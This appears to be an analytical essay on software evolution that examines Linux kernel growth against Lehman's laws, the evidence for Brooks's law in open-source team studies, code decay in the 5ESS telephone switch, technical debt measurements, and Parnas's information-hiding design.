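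This doesn't establish a law that software keeps doubling every 42 months. Half of the histories were shorter than four and a half years, which is time for one doubling and part of another at most. Growth rates varied widely, from 8% a year at the lower quartile to 47% at the upper. Hatton and colleagues also deliberately selected projects with continuing, generally increasing development, so stagnant programs were unlikely to lower the overall growth rate.

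Hatton and colleagues found no relation between a project's size and its growth rate. The complexity brake should slow large programs more than small ones, but the data could hide such a slowdown because programs that have grown quickly are more likely to be large. They also pointed out that steady percentage growth would need an exponentially growing supply of developers, but their data don't include how many people worked on each program.

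### Output per contributor

Linux's growth can be compared with its number of contributors. Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics* gives 389 developers for version 2.6.11 and 1,150 for version 2.6.30. Jonathan Corbet, an editor of the Linux news site LWN, regularly publishes the number of developers and changes in each release. The first two rows of the table draw on Corbet (2008) and Corbet (2009), the next two on LWN and Design-Reuse's *Some 3.13 development statistics*, and later rows on Corbet (2017), Corbet (2021, *Some 5.14 development statistics*) and Corbet (2025, *Some 6.16 development statistics*). The number of lines added in 4.12 is from Linux Today.

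| Version | Year | Developers | Changes | Changes per developer | Lines added | Lines added per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6.25 | 2008 | 1,174 | 12,269 | 10.5 | 767,000 | 653 |
| 2.6.31 | 2009 | 1,146 | 10,663 | 9.3 | 903,000 | 788 |
| 3.7 | 2012 | 1,271 | about 12,000 | 9.4 | 719,000 | 566 |
| 3.13 | 2014 | 1,339 | about 12,000 | 9.0 | 446,000 | 333 |
| 4.12 | 2017 | 1,825 | 14,821 | 8.1 | 1,203,000 | 659 |
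| 5.14 | 2021 | 1,912 | 14,735 | 7.7 | 861,000 | 450 |
| 6.16 | 2025 | 2,057 | 14,639 | 7.1 | – | – |
| 7.0 | 2026 | 2,362 | 14,251 | 6.0 | – | – |

Lines added per developer show no clear trend, and a few bulk additions can change the figure a lot. In *Linux 7.1-rc1*, the announcement of a test version, Torvalds notes that one update of register definitions for AMD graphics chips made up about a quarter of the patch. But the table gives no evidence that each contributor has become more productive. The kernel grew faster largely because more people worked on it.

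The number of changes per developer has fallen by about 40% since 2008. Part of the reason could be an influx of newcomers, who usually contribute little at first. The number of first-time contributors rose from 334 in version 4.12 to 489 in version 7.0. If each of them made only one change, the average for other developers fell from 9.7 changes to 7.3 between those versions, so newcomers account for only part of the fall. The rest could come from other occasional contributors, larger changes, harder work or more time spent on coordination, but these figures are not enough to separate their effects.

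The number of changes per release hardly moved between 2017 and early 2026, although the number of developers rose by 29%. There were exceptions, such as version 6.14, for which *Development statistics for the 6.15 kernel* (Corbet, 2025) reports only 11,003 changes. But Corbet described version 7.0's total as fairly typical. Activity then increased, with more than 15,000 changes in version 7.1 and, according to Phoronix, nearly 20,000 in the opening phase of work on 7.4. Corbet suspected that AI tools were helping newcomers find and fix faults, but he called this a guess. Only 31 changes in version 7.0 were labeled as AI-assisted.

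A shortage of reviewers could produce such a plateau. Maintainers, the developers responsible for particular parts of the kernel, decide which changes to accept, and each extra contributor gives them more to read. Bootlin, a consulting company, reports in *Linux 7.1 was released* that its engineers contributed 116 changes to that version and reviewed or merged 137 from other people. In version 7.0, 54% of changes carried a label naming a reviewer. These figures show that review is a large part of the work, but not that it has become a bottleneck.

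According to LWN's *The 7.0 kernel has been released*, Torvalds reported a continuing stream of small fixes in the last week before release. He suspected that AI tools would keep finding obscure faults "for a while", but considered the fixes harmless enough to release on schedule.

### Which of Lehman's laws Linux contradicts

Linux contradicts the claim that a program's work rate stays the same throughout its life. Israeli and Feitelson called this claim "patently false" for Linux if taken at face value, but they still counted the law as probably supported, because developers released new versions at a steady pace and handled a fairly constant share of the files each time. That verdict is too generous, because a constant share of a growing number of files means a growing amount of work. Lehman later added that the rate may be constant only during phases of a program's life, which fits Linux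 better. The years from 2017 to early 2026 could be one such phase, but the law predicts very little if researchers can choose the phases afterwards.

Turski's inverse-square model and the broader expectation that large systems must gain less and less as they grow also fail for Linux. The 1978 form of the familiarity law, which sets a safe maximum for growth in one release, fits Linux poorly. Version 4.12 gained just over a million lines, yet Corbet considered it a fairly normal cycle in many ways. If most of the new code is in drivers, few developers have to become familiar with all of it. However, Israeli and Feitelson attributed the long delay before version 2.4 to an attempt to include too many new features at once, which is the kind of trouble Lehman expected.

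Whether Linux follows Lehman's law of self-regulation remains unsettled. Israeli and Feitelson found that an unusually large increase in version 2.6 was nearly always followed by a below-average one, and saw this as possible support for the law. But numbers that vary randomly around an average would show much the same pattern, because most values that follow an unusually high one are lower.

Linux easily fits the laws of continuing change and continuing growth. The law of increasing complexity matters most for the complexity brake, and Linux neither confirms nor contradicts it. The share of modules handled in each release rose steeply in OS/360, but the corresponding share of files in Linux stayed roughly level while releases kept coming at similar intervals. This is some evidence against growing entanglement, though the share is as crude a measure for Linux as it was for OS/360.

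A direct test would need records of working hours. Israeli and Feitelson noted that these are hard to get from companies and harder still from open-source projects, where it may not even be clear what counts as working time. The kernel's history shows that thousands of people could keep adding to a very large program, but not whether each addition took longer.

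## Brooks's law and the output of larger programming teams

Between 2008 and early 2026, the number of changes per developer in the Linux kernel fell by about 40%, and the published figures can't show why. One possible reason is that people on larger teams spend more of their time coordinating. Brooks made this argument from his experience managing OS/360 in 1964 and 1965, long before there was open-source data to test it with.

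### The staffing of OS/360

Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that more than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, including programmers, technical writers, machine operators and clerks. Designing, building and documenting the system took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It was late, needed more memory than planned, and cost several times the estimate.

Brooks particularly blamed himself for one staffing decision on OS/360. The project needed a detailed specification of how the system would behave for its users. The manager of ten designers wanted ten months to write it, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager promised to deliver it on time with his 150 programmers, who would otherwise have had little to do. Brooks gave them the job. They finished three months late, taking as long as the designers had requested, and he thought the specification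 was much worse than the designers would have produced. He estimated that the lack of a unified design added a year to debugging. Nobody knows whether the designers would have finished in ten months.

### How extra people can delay a project

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Brooks introduced it as an outrageous oversimplification and gave several reasons why extra people may not help.

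Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan of work, usually from an experienced programmer who then has less time for the project. The total training effort rises in proportion to the number of newcomers.

Adding programmers also can't speed up tasks in which each step depends on the result of the last. Brooks compared such tasks to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. He thought debugging was largely sequential, and most of the projects he examined had spent half their time on testing.

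People who share a task have to communicate. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two people form one pair, three form three, and four form six.

These causes differ in how much they depend on the programmers being human. Steps that must be done in order would constrain any designer, while the effort of training depends on how fast newcomers learn. The effort of communication depends on who is communicating and on how much the parts of the program affect each other.

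Brooks supported his law with a hypothetical example. Three programmers have four months for a job estimated at 12 person-months, but they need two months to finish the first month's work. If the rest of the estimate was right, 9 person-months remain and the deadline is two months away. The manager adds two people. One of the original programmers spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress that month, leaving 7 person-months of work. The five people finish this in another 1.4 months, so the project takes 4.4 months in total, compared with the 5 months the original three would have needed.

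So if training were the only loss of time, the extra people would still have helped. Brooks concluded that the project would be just as late with them as without them, because dividing the work among five people instead of three wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. He didn't estimate these losses. They would have to total 3 person-months for the two plans to finish together, and more than that for the law to hold.

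The amount of work left also matters. Suppose the three programmers still had 36 person-months of work left, enough for a year. With two newcomers and the same losses from training and redivision, the team would finish in 8.4 months. The law is therefore most plausible near the end of a project, when newcomers have little time to make up for those losses. According to Schweik and English's *Brooks' Versus Linus' Law* (2007), Abdel-Hamid and Madnick argued in 1990 that whether the law holds also depends on other features of the project. Schweik and English suggest that exceptionally skilled newcomers might make a difference.

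### The cost of communication between pairs

The entry *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, explains the law by communication alone: the benefit of dividing work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, and the cost of coordinating them grows with its square. A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose each person supplies 40 hours a week, and each pair costs the team one hour a week. The hours left for programming are then

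40*n* − *n*(*n* − 1)/2

| People | Pairs, and hours spent on communication | Hours left for programming | Hours left per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 355 | 35.5 |
| 20 | 190 | 610 | 30.5 |
| 40 | 780 | 820 | 20.5 |
| 41 | 820 | 820 | 20 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 630 | 10.5 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 40 | 0.5 |

Person number *n* brings 40 hours but forms *n* − 1 new pairs. The 41st person therefore adds nothing to the team's output, and each person after that reduces it. Output per person starts to fall much earlier, with the second person. A team can therefore be well below the size that maximizes its total output even though each member produces less than they would in a smaller team.

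A large team has far more time for programming if people talk only within small groups. If 80 people work in ten groups of eight, each group has 28 pairs and keeps 292 of its 320 hours for programming, for a total of 2,920 hours. If one member of each group also coordinates with the other groups' representatives, the 45 additional pairs reduce the total to 2,875 hours, compared with 40 when all 80 people talk to each other. Under these rules, total output rises until there are 292 groups, or more than 2,300 people.

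Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote an influential essay on open-source development, made a similar objection to Brooks. Schweik and English quote him as saying that Brooks's analysis assumes everybody talks to everybody else, whereas most open-source developers work on separate tasks and only a small core group has the full communication overhead. But this works only if the software can be divided into separate tasks. If a change in one group's module forces changes in another's, the two groups have to talk, so coupling in the code also increases communication overhead.

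Brooks didn't think everyone had to talk to everyone either. He favoured Harlan Mills's proposal for ten-person "surgical teams", in which one chief programmer designs and writes the program while the others support that work with tasks such as testing, building tools and editing documentation. A project of 200 people would then have only 20 chief programmers to coordinate, who form 190 pairs, compared with 19,900 for the whole staff. Brooks could report only one small trial of such a team, which had gone very well.

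Brooks worked out why a single small team of experts couldn't have replaced the OS/360 staff. Suppose ten people were each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and lighter communication multiplied their productivity by seven again. They would still have needed about ten years to do 5,000 person-years of work, and by then the system might have been obsolete.

### Rising or falling output in open-source projects

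Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, reported that larger groups produce more per person. They studied 164 open-source projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. For each five-day period, they compared the number of active developers with the number of commits (saved sets of changes) they made. On average, output grew as the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3. At that rate, doubling the number of active developers multiplies output by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, which is 26% more per person.

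One of their two explanations is that developers prompt each other's work, for example when one person's change draws attention to a fault that someone else then repairs.

The other explanation is that a few developers do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Suppose the share of developers who make more than *r* commits is *r*^(−μ). Among *c* developers, about *c* × *r*^(−μ) make more than *r* commits. That number is one when *r* = *c*^(1/μ), which is roughly the output of the group's most productive member. If μ is below 1, that person makes such a large share of the commits that the group's total grows at the same rate. With μ = 3/4 the exponent is 4/3, so the top developer makes 16 commits in a group of 8 and about 40 in a group of 16. Output per person rises even though nobody has become more productive by working with others. For the Apache web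 server, however, the measured μ of 0.92 implies an exponent of only about 1.1, well below the 1.5 that Sornette and colleagues observed.

Measuring output over five-day periods could also have produced some of the effect. Shortly before a release, more developers are likely to be active and each is likely to make more commits. Comparing that week with a quiet one would show higher output per person in the larger group, even though the team was the same.

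Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, found instead that developers in larger teams each produced less, based on 58 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people produce less individually as their group gets bigger. Scholtes and colleagues counted everyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days as a team member, because a developer inactive for longer had less than a 10% chance of returning. They measured output by the number of characters changed. Developers changed about 1,000 characters each on average in weeks when more than 50 were active, and at least ten times as many when only a few were active.

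Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, report the size of the effect that Scholtes and colleagues found. The number of characters changed per active developer scaled with team size to the power of −0.36, so it fell by 22% with each doubling of the team. But team size explained only 8% of the variation.

Adrian Colyer, who summarised the study on his blog, pointed out that casual contributors lower this average, much as newcomers may in Linux. He wanted to know how the core developers' output changes as the project grows, which the averages don't show.

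Better evidence that coordination lowers output per person came from records of who had edited whose code. Output per person fell most steeply in ZF2, a framework for building websites, where many developers changed the same parts of the code. It fell least in Specs, a collection of descriptions of more than 7,000 software libraries, where a separate small team maintained each entry. Specs is an extreme case and hardly a single program, but the pattern held across the 58 projects. In those where output per person fell steeply, developers also had to build on the work of many more colleagues as the team grew. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) found that developers are less productive when they edit other people's code than when they edit their own.

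### Why the studies disagreed

Scholtes and colleagues objected to counting commits. They argued that the total must grow at least in proportion to the number of active developers, because a developer has to make at least one commit to count as active. Maillart and Sornette answered with an example in which 5 developers make 32 commits and 25 developers make only 86. The total can therefore grow more slowly than the number of developers, at least until each developer makes only one commit.

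Maillart and Sornette thought the choice of projects mattered more. Of the 164 projects in the earlier study, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, while Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. Maillart and Sornette concluded that their result held only for up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that output per person might well fall in larger projects.

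Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, also blamed the choice of projects. About 59% of the active GitHub projects that met their initial criteria had only two to four developers, so a random sample would consist mostly of tiny teams. To include larger teams, they sorted projects into ten ranges of team size and sampled from each, which gave them 201 projects with teams of up to 1,711 people. They left out the Linux kernel because of problems with its data.

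Gote and colleagues tried eight measures of output, including commits, characters, lines and cyclomatic complexity, and found that most of them rose and fell together. On every measure, output per person was lower in larger teams, by 13% to 21% for each doubling of team size, so the choice of measure can't explain why the earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. For two of the measures, output per person peaked at 7 or 19 people, but this peak disappeared once they took account of how developers edited each other's code.

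That adjustment also raised the estimated fall to between 22% and 30%. The adjusted figures compare teams of different sizes whose members edit the code of the same number of colleagues. But someone who gets more done will probably edit more people's code, so the adjustment may partly remove what it is supposed to explain. The unadjusted figures are a better guide to how large and small teams differ. They also imply that a team twice as large produces 58% to 74% more in total, so they show no sign of the collapse in the model where everybody talks to everybody. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer all worked on this study too, so it is not an independent check on their earlier result.

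Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, ran a more independent test by applying each of the two original methods to both sets of projects. The table shows the number of projects in which output per person rose with team size.

| Method | Projects of Sornette and colleagues | Projects of Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
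| The same, without discarding weak results | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| The same, without each project's first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The results depended more on the method than on the projects. When Gut and Goldman applied the method of Sornette and colleagues to the large projects that Scholtes and colleagues had chosen, nearly all of them showed rising output per person. This finding also counts against Maillart and Sornette's explanation.

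Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. They could reproduce the result of Sornette and colleagues only by discarding every period in which the relation between group size and output was not statistically significant. This mostly removes periods in which output hardly rose with group size, and so inflates the average. Scholtes and colleagues had included the early days of each project, when one or two people may upload code that they wrote before joining GitHub, which makes a tiny team's output look enormous. Gut and Goldman also learned from Maillart that the 2014 study had measured output in files changed, not in commits, the published measure.

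About half of the original gap remained after both biases were removed and all the projects were pooled. The different time periods could explain much of what remained, though Gut and Goldman did not test this. Sornette and colleagues counted people active in the same five days, while Scholtes and colleagues counted everyone active in the past 295 days. The first count rises in busy weeks, and the second includes many people who are inactive at the time. For hiring decisions, the longer period is closer to the usual meaning of "team", but neither study shows what would happen if a given team added people.

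### Project size in cost models

Models for estimating the cost of commercial software usually relate effort to the size of the program instead of the size of the team. In COCOMO II, which Barry Boehm and colleagues developed in the 1990s, effort is proportional to

size^*E*

If *E* is above 1, a program twice as large takes more than twice the effort. In the 2000 version of the model, *E* ranges from 0.91 to about 1.23, depending on ratings of five features of the project, including how familiar the task is and how well the people work together. So a program ten times as large needs 8 to 17 times the effort. With average ratings, *E* is about 1.10, and output per hour falls by 7% each time the program doubles in size.

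Other evidence is less consistent. In *Scale economies in new software development* (1989), Banker and Kemerer examined eight sets of project data and concluded that output per hour can rise with size among small projects and fall among large ones. Gut and Goldman describe a 2018 analysis of industrial projects by Lavazza and colleagues, which found no statistically clear effect of size on productivity in most cases. Larger projects were more productive in Java and Visual Basic, and less productive in the older language PL/I.

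These exponents compare separate projects of different sizes, so they do not directly measure the complexity brake. A large program may take more effort per line because its parts interact, because it needs more people, or because customers expect more of it.

### Late projects and large teams

None of the GitHub studies tested Brooks's law as he stated it. Most open-source projects have no fixed deadline, so they can't be late in his sense, and the studies compared teams of different sizes instead of tracking what happened after a manager added people. The law still rests mainly on Brooks's experience and on arithmetic that works only if training new people and redividing the work take more time than the new people save. It is sound advice for the last months of a project, but nobody has shown that it holds for every late project.

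Schweik and English presented their study as a test of Brooks's law. They classified 107,747 projects on SourceForge, a site for open-source code, mainly by whether developers kept releasing new versions that people downloaded. Projects with more developers were more likely to succeed. But successful projects also attract developers, and a project can succeed while each member produces less than they would in a smaller team.

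There is better evidence that output per person tends to be lower in larger open-source teams, at least when researchers count everyone who has contributed over several months. But in the data of Gote and colleagues, team size alone explained at most 13% of the variation in output per person. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from coordination. Large teams often work on large, old programs, and Gote and colleagues did not adjust for the size or age of the code. If such code is harder to change, that alone would lower output per person in large teams.

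## A telephone switch whose code became harder to change

In *Does Code Decay?* (2001), Eick, Graves and colleagues examined whether old code is harder to change. They used about fifteen years of change records for the software of the 5ESS, a telephone switch from AT&T and later Lucent. A switch connects calls, and its software also provides services such as call waiting and caller ID.

The whole system had about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. They felt almost unanimously that the code was getting worse and becoming harder and more expensive to change. To test this, Eick and colleagues analysed one subsystem of about 2,500 files in 100 modules, where a module is a directory of related files. Its records listed 130,000 edits to single files, grouped into 27,000 "modification requests", each roughly one piece of work for a developer. The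 records included the files, the lines added and deleted, the date and the developer, but not the hours worked.

### What counts as decay

Eick and colleagues call code decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of the change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. The company had to meet its schedules and quality standards, so decay should have shown up mainly as extra hours of work.

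Code that is harder to change than before is not necessarily "harder than it should be". The switch's designers had assumed that telephones stay in one place, and later developers had to support mobile phones that move between radio cells. That would have been a big job in any program, and the old assumption made it bigger. Nobody can observe how long the job should have taken, so Eick and colleagues looked for symptoms of decay instead.

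### More files per change

The clearest symptom they found was the number of files that a change touched. In well-divided code, most changes affect only one part. The share of modification requests that touched more than one file fell during the subsystem's early development, to less than 2% in 1989, and then rose to more than 5% in 1996. The rise was statistically significant except when they averaged the data over very short periods, which left too much noise to see a trend.

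The share of requests that touched more than one file more than doubled, from about 2% to about 5%, but even in 1996 nearly 95% touched a single file. If a change to several files took three times as long as a change to one, this increase would make the average change take only about 6% longer.

Eick and colleagues acknowledge that the subsystem's growth could explain part of the rise. A change in the organisation may also have contributed. One group working on the switch first gave each module an owner, so a new feature needed work from the owner of every module involved. It later gave each feature an owner, who edited whatever files the feature required. One developer's request could then cover files that several people would previously have changed under separate requests, even if the code had not become more tangled.

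They also drew a map of the modules, placing two modules close together if developers had often changed both in the same request. The map for 1988 showed two clusters, of 11 and 26 modules. By 1996 these had merged, which suggests that two parts of the program were no longer largely independent. The distance between the clusters, relative to their spread, was 6.4 in 1988, 3.8 in 1989 and 3.6 in 1996. Nearly all of the measured drop came between 1988 and 1989, before the share of multi-file changes began to rise. Each map used all the changes up to its date, though, which may have hidden some of the later drop.

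### Faults and working hours

Eick and colleagues next predicted how many faults each module would have over two years. In their best model, every earlier change to a module adds to its expected faults in proportion to

e^(−0.75·a) × log(lines added + lines deleted)

where *a* is the age of the change in years. A change made a year ago counts 47% as much as a new one of the same size, and a change made four years ago counts 5% as much. Once the model included the size and date of past changes, the size of the module and standard measures of its complexity did not improve the predictions. Neither did the number of developers who had worked on it, which is some evidence against blaming poor coordination.

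This shows that changes cause faults, but not that the code was becoming riskier to change. Showing that would require evidence that a change to a heavily reworked module causes more faults than a similar change to a fresh one, but the model treats all modules alike. The influence of old changes fades, which suggests that a module recovers if people leave it alone, probably because they find and repair its faults. In a second, weaker model, code had about a third fewer faults than otherwise similar code that was a year younger.

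The evidence on effort is the most relevant to the complexity brake, and also the thinnest. The company recorded hours only for whole features, and Eick and colleagues had data for 54 of them. They fitted this formula:

log(1 + hours) = 0.32 + 0.13·[log(1 + files)]² − 0.09·[log(1 + lines deleted)]² + 0.12·log(1 + lines added)·log(1 + lines deleted) + 0.11·log(1 + calendar time) − 0.47·log(1 + edits)

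If the logarithms are natural, a feature that touches 20 files takes almost 60% more hours than one that touches 10, when everything else is equal. But touching more files usually means more edits, because each edit concerns one file. If the edits also double, from 10 to 20, the increase is only about 17%. Eick and colleagues traced the odd link between more edits and fewer hours to about five features that had taken a lot of work but few edits. The formula explains 38% of the variation, and they called the results suggestive but not definitive. The formula also has no term for the date, so it can't show whether similar features took longer in 1996 than in 1989.

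They gave three reasons why a change that touches many files should be harder. Developers have to ask colleagues about files they don't know, the change is more likely to affect the connections between parts, and it is bigger. A developer who knew every file wouldn't need to ask colleagues, but would still face the other two difficulties. The data can't show how much each contributed.

Eick and colleagues found the evidence for decay persuasive on the whole, but they saw no sign of "dramatic, widespread decay". After fifteen years, the company could still add new features to the switch.

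### Technical debt

Programmers now usually call this problem technical debt. Cunningham (1992) introduced the comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on a program for managing short-term investments. He wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. Until they do, the time they lose to "not-quite-right code" is the interest, and he warned that enough debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

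If a shortcut saves ten days now but makes each later change to that code take half a day longer, the ten days are the principal and the extra half-days are the interest.

| Later changes to the code | Interest paid | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 days | 10 days saved |
| 10 | 5 days | 5 days saved |
| 20 | 10 days | No difference |
| 60 | 30 days | 20 days lost |

Repaying the debt means doing the work properly later, which may take longer because other code now relies on the shortcut. A 12-day repayment is worthwhile only if the team expects more than 24 further changes. The extra time already spent on past changes doesn't matter for this decision, because the team can't get it back.

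The example also shows how work could come to a standstill. If the team takes one such shortcut every month in code that every change involves, and never fixes any of them, each change will take 12 extra days after two years.

The comparison with a loan fails in several ways. A bank tells its borrowers what they owe, but nobody knows the balance of a technical debt. To work out the interest, a team would have to know how long each change would have taken in better code. The interest also doesn't build up with time, as it does on a loan, but is due only when someone works on the code. Ugly code that nobody touches doesn't slow later changes, and if the owner retires the program, its debts disappear.

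A team can also take on debt without choosing to. The switch's designers took no shortcut when they assumed that telephones stay in one place. In a 2009 video, *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham said that he had never favoured writing code poorly. He used "debt" to mean code that reflects a partial understanding of the problem, which programmers should reorganise as they learn more. Many people now also use the term for careless work.

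The programmer Martin Fowler thinks the metaphor makes borrowing look too attractive. In *Technical Debt*, he argues that low quality speeds up delivery only until a certain point, which teams reach within weeks. In the example above, a team that changed the code every working day would make its twentieth change after four weeks.

### Prices put on debt

Researchers have tried to measure the interest by asking developers. In *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (2019), Besker, Martini and Bosch had 43 developers report twice a week for seven weeks how much of their time they had wasted because of technical debt. The average was 23% and the median 17%. Six developers reported losing more than half their time. Besker and colleagues say a second study, of 47 developers at a German company, confirmed the main results.

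If the 23% figure is right, removing all the debt would give developers about 30% more useful time. But to estimate that figure, the developers had to compare their actual work with work on imaginary code that had no debt, and people disagree about what such code would be like. One developer thought it quite reasonable to spend a quarter of the time maintaining old code, while a manager called the same loss unacceptable.

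The losses did not rise steadily with the age of the software. They were lowest, at 15%, for systems between five and ten years old and highest, at 55%, for systems over twenty years old, though only two developers worked on the oldest systems. On about a quarter of the occasions, developers said that existing debt had forced them to add more, though usually only a little. If existing debt leads to more debt, interest could grow faster than in the example with monthly shortcuts, but seven weeks is too short to show whether it does.

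Sturtevant's MIT doctoral thesis, *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (2013), used company records instead of developers' opinions. He studied eight releases of a commercial product as it grew from 5.5 to 7 million lines of C++. He sorted its files by their direct and indirect dependencies and counted the changes that developers made to fix bugs. The last column, derived from the coefficients of his statistical model, compares files of the same size, age and cyclomatic complexity that developers had changed equally often for reasons other than fixing bugs.

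| Type of file | Depends on many files | Many files depend on it | Bug fixes compared with a peripheral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral | No | No | 1 |
| Utility | No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Control | Yes | No | 2.4 |
| Core | Yes | Yes | 3.4 |

Sturtevant's counts also cover coupling, which the studies of Linux and PHP programs did not measure. Between the first and the last release, the core grew from 35% of all files to 49%, while the average cyclomatic complexity score per file fell by a fifth. So the parts of a program can become more entangled even as they get simpler on average, as Lehman's second law would lead one to expect in a program that people keep extending. However, the coupling measure counts even very indirect dependencies, so one new link can connect a whole group of files to the core without making any of them noticeably harder to change.

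Sturtevant also reported that differences in this kind of complexity could account for a 50% drop in developers' productivity and a tenfold increase in staff turnover. He measured productivity by the lines of code each of 178 developers produced per release. Developers who work in the core may write fewer lines because each line needs more care, so the drop in useful output may differ from 50%.

*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) studied 39 companies' codebases with a tool that scores each file's quality from 1 to 10. Files in the worst category had 15 times as many reported defects as healthy files, and resolving an issue in them took 124% longer on average. Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the tool. The codebases belonged to its customers, and the paper keeps the selection method confidential. The firm benefits from alarming results, though that doesn't make them wrong. CodeScene's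 marketing paper *Business costs of technical debt* also uses the 23% from Besker and colleagues' study as the low end of what "the average organization" wastes, though the 43 developers in that study were a convenience sample.

The headline defect figure in *Code Red* is a count per file, not per line, so the worst files may have more defects partly because they are longer. The headline time figure, about 5 days for healthy files and 12 for the worst, is calendar time from the start of work to the last edit, so it may include time spent on other work. When one edit changed several files, *Code Red* counted the full time for each file.

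The worst category also contained only 350 of the 30,737 files. If every file had matched the healthy ones, the average time across all files would have been about 9% lower. The actual reduction could be larger, because developers probably change bad files more often, but it would be far from the doubling of speed that Tornhill and Borg advertise.

### Whether tangled code causes slow work

The good and bad code compared in these studies may do different jobs. Suppose an airline's booking program has one module that prints receipts and another that calculates fares under thousands of rules and exceptions. The fare module will probably have more tangled code, more defects and slower changes because fares are complicated. In Brooks's terms, much of its complexity is essential. Even if a team refactored it, changes might still take nearly as long.

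Sturtevant's adjustments for size, age and cyclomatic complexity remove part of this problem, but no standard measure captures how hard a file's task is. Core files may also do the work customers use most, so people notice more of their faults. But if managers give the hardest files to their best developers, the records will make those files look easier to change than they are.

Tornhill and Borg concede that repeated repairs may have made the code bad, rather than the reverse, and that developers under time pressure may write worse code. They suggest randomised trials, in which a team would clean up files chosen at random. Comparing results before and after refactoring would be less reliable, because teams tend to refactor after an unusually bad period, when results might have improved anyway.

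The telephone study avoids some of these problems by following the same subsystem for years. But customers kept asking for new kinds of features, and the later ones may have been harder to build in any program.

### Whether code has to decay

Eick and colleagues thought that all sufficiently large projects would decay to some extent. They also stressed that code decays only because people change it or the code around it, so developers can slow or reverse the decay. Cunningham's team had revised or rewritten the mature parts of its program many times, and he credited this with keeping the program understandable. But the team was small, with about four megabytes of source code, and every member knew all of it at least in general terms.

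Other programmers have doubted that changes must become more expensive. In a 2003 interview with Cunningham, Venners quotes Kent Beck, who described exponentially rising costs as a universal assumption of software engineering. Beck suggested that the right technology and working habits could avoid the rise.

Even if they can, the upkeep takes time. A team that loses 23% of its hours to debt would save time overall if refactoring removed the debt and took less than 23% of its hours. Besker and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that companies already spend about a quarter of their development time managing debt. The two figures come from different samples and may partly count the same work, but they suggest that refactoring saves many teams little or no time. Belady and Lehman had predicted that the share of time needed for upkeep would rise as a program grows, but none of these studies tracked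 that share long enough to test the prediction.

Some decay also happens before anyone can prevent it. Tidying the code in the early 1980s would not have prepared the switch for mobile phones unless its designers had guessed what customers would want. Once the need was clear, the company could have redesigned the affected parts, but whether that made sense depended on how many more changes it expected. An owner who plans to replace a program in two years may be right to leave its design problems unfixed and let the code get worse, even if the programmers know how to prevent it.

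## Mozilla's redesign and what modular structure achieves

The designers of the telephone switch could not have known that customers would want mobile phones, but designers often know which of their decisions are likely to change, even if they can't tell what will replace them. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, proposed putting each such decision in its own module, so that changing it later would mean editing only that module. If programmers could do this for every change, a program could grow without becoming harder to change. Few programs offer a test of this, but researchers have measured coupling in the Mozilla web browser before and after its programmers reorganised it in 1998 to make it more modular.

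### Two ways to divide the same program

Parnas's example was a small program that produces an index. It reads lines of text and repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, until every word has come first once. It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a line under any of its words. The line "code decays slowly" also appears as "decays slowly code" and "slowly code decays".

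Parnas thought most programmers would write one module for each step (input, shifting, alphabetising and output), plus a master control that runs the others in order. The input module packs four characters of text into each unit of memory, and the later modules read that memory directly. Parnas counted every module as affected by a switch to one character per unit, which a programmer might make for speed. The input module would have to write the new format, the shifting module find the start of each word in it, the alphabetising module compare characters in it, and the output module print from it.

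His alternative puts all the code that depends on how the text is stored in a separate line-storage module. The other modules get each character by calling `CHAR(r, w, c)`, which returns character c of word w in line r. If the storage format changes, a programmer rewrites the inside of the line-storage module, and existing calls to `CHAR` still work.

Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module contains a design decision, and its interface, meaning the functions and data that other modules may use, reveals as little as possible about that decision. He compared the two designs on five likely changes:

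| Decision that changes | Modules to edit if divided by steps | Modules to edit if divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters together | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

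Parnas pointed out that both designs could produce the same running program. They differ only in the source text, so the difference matters only to people who have to read or change it.

Changing the storage format takes fewer edits in the information-hiding design, whether or not a human makes them. Parnas also expected two benefits that depend more on human limits. Separate groups could start work sooner, because they would need to agree only on a few function names and inputs instead of designing shared tables together. A programmer could also understand one module at a time, whereas the step-by-step design made sense only as a whole. Parnas called this last point his subjective judgement.

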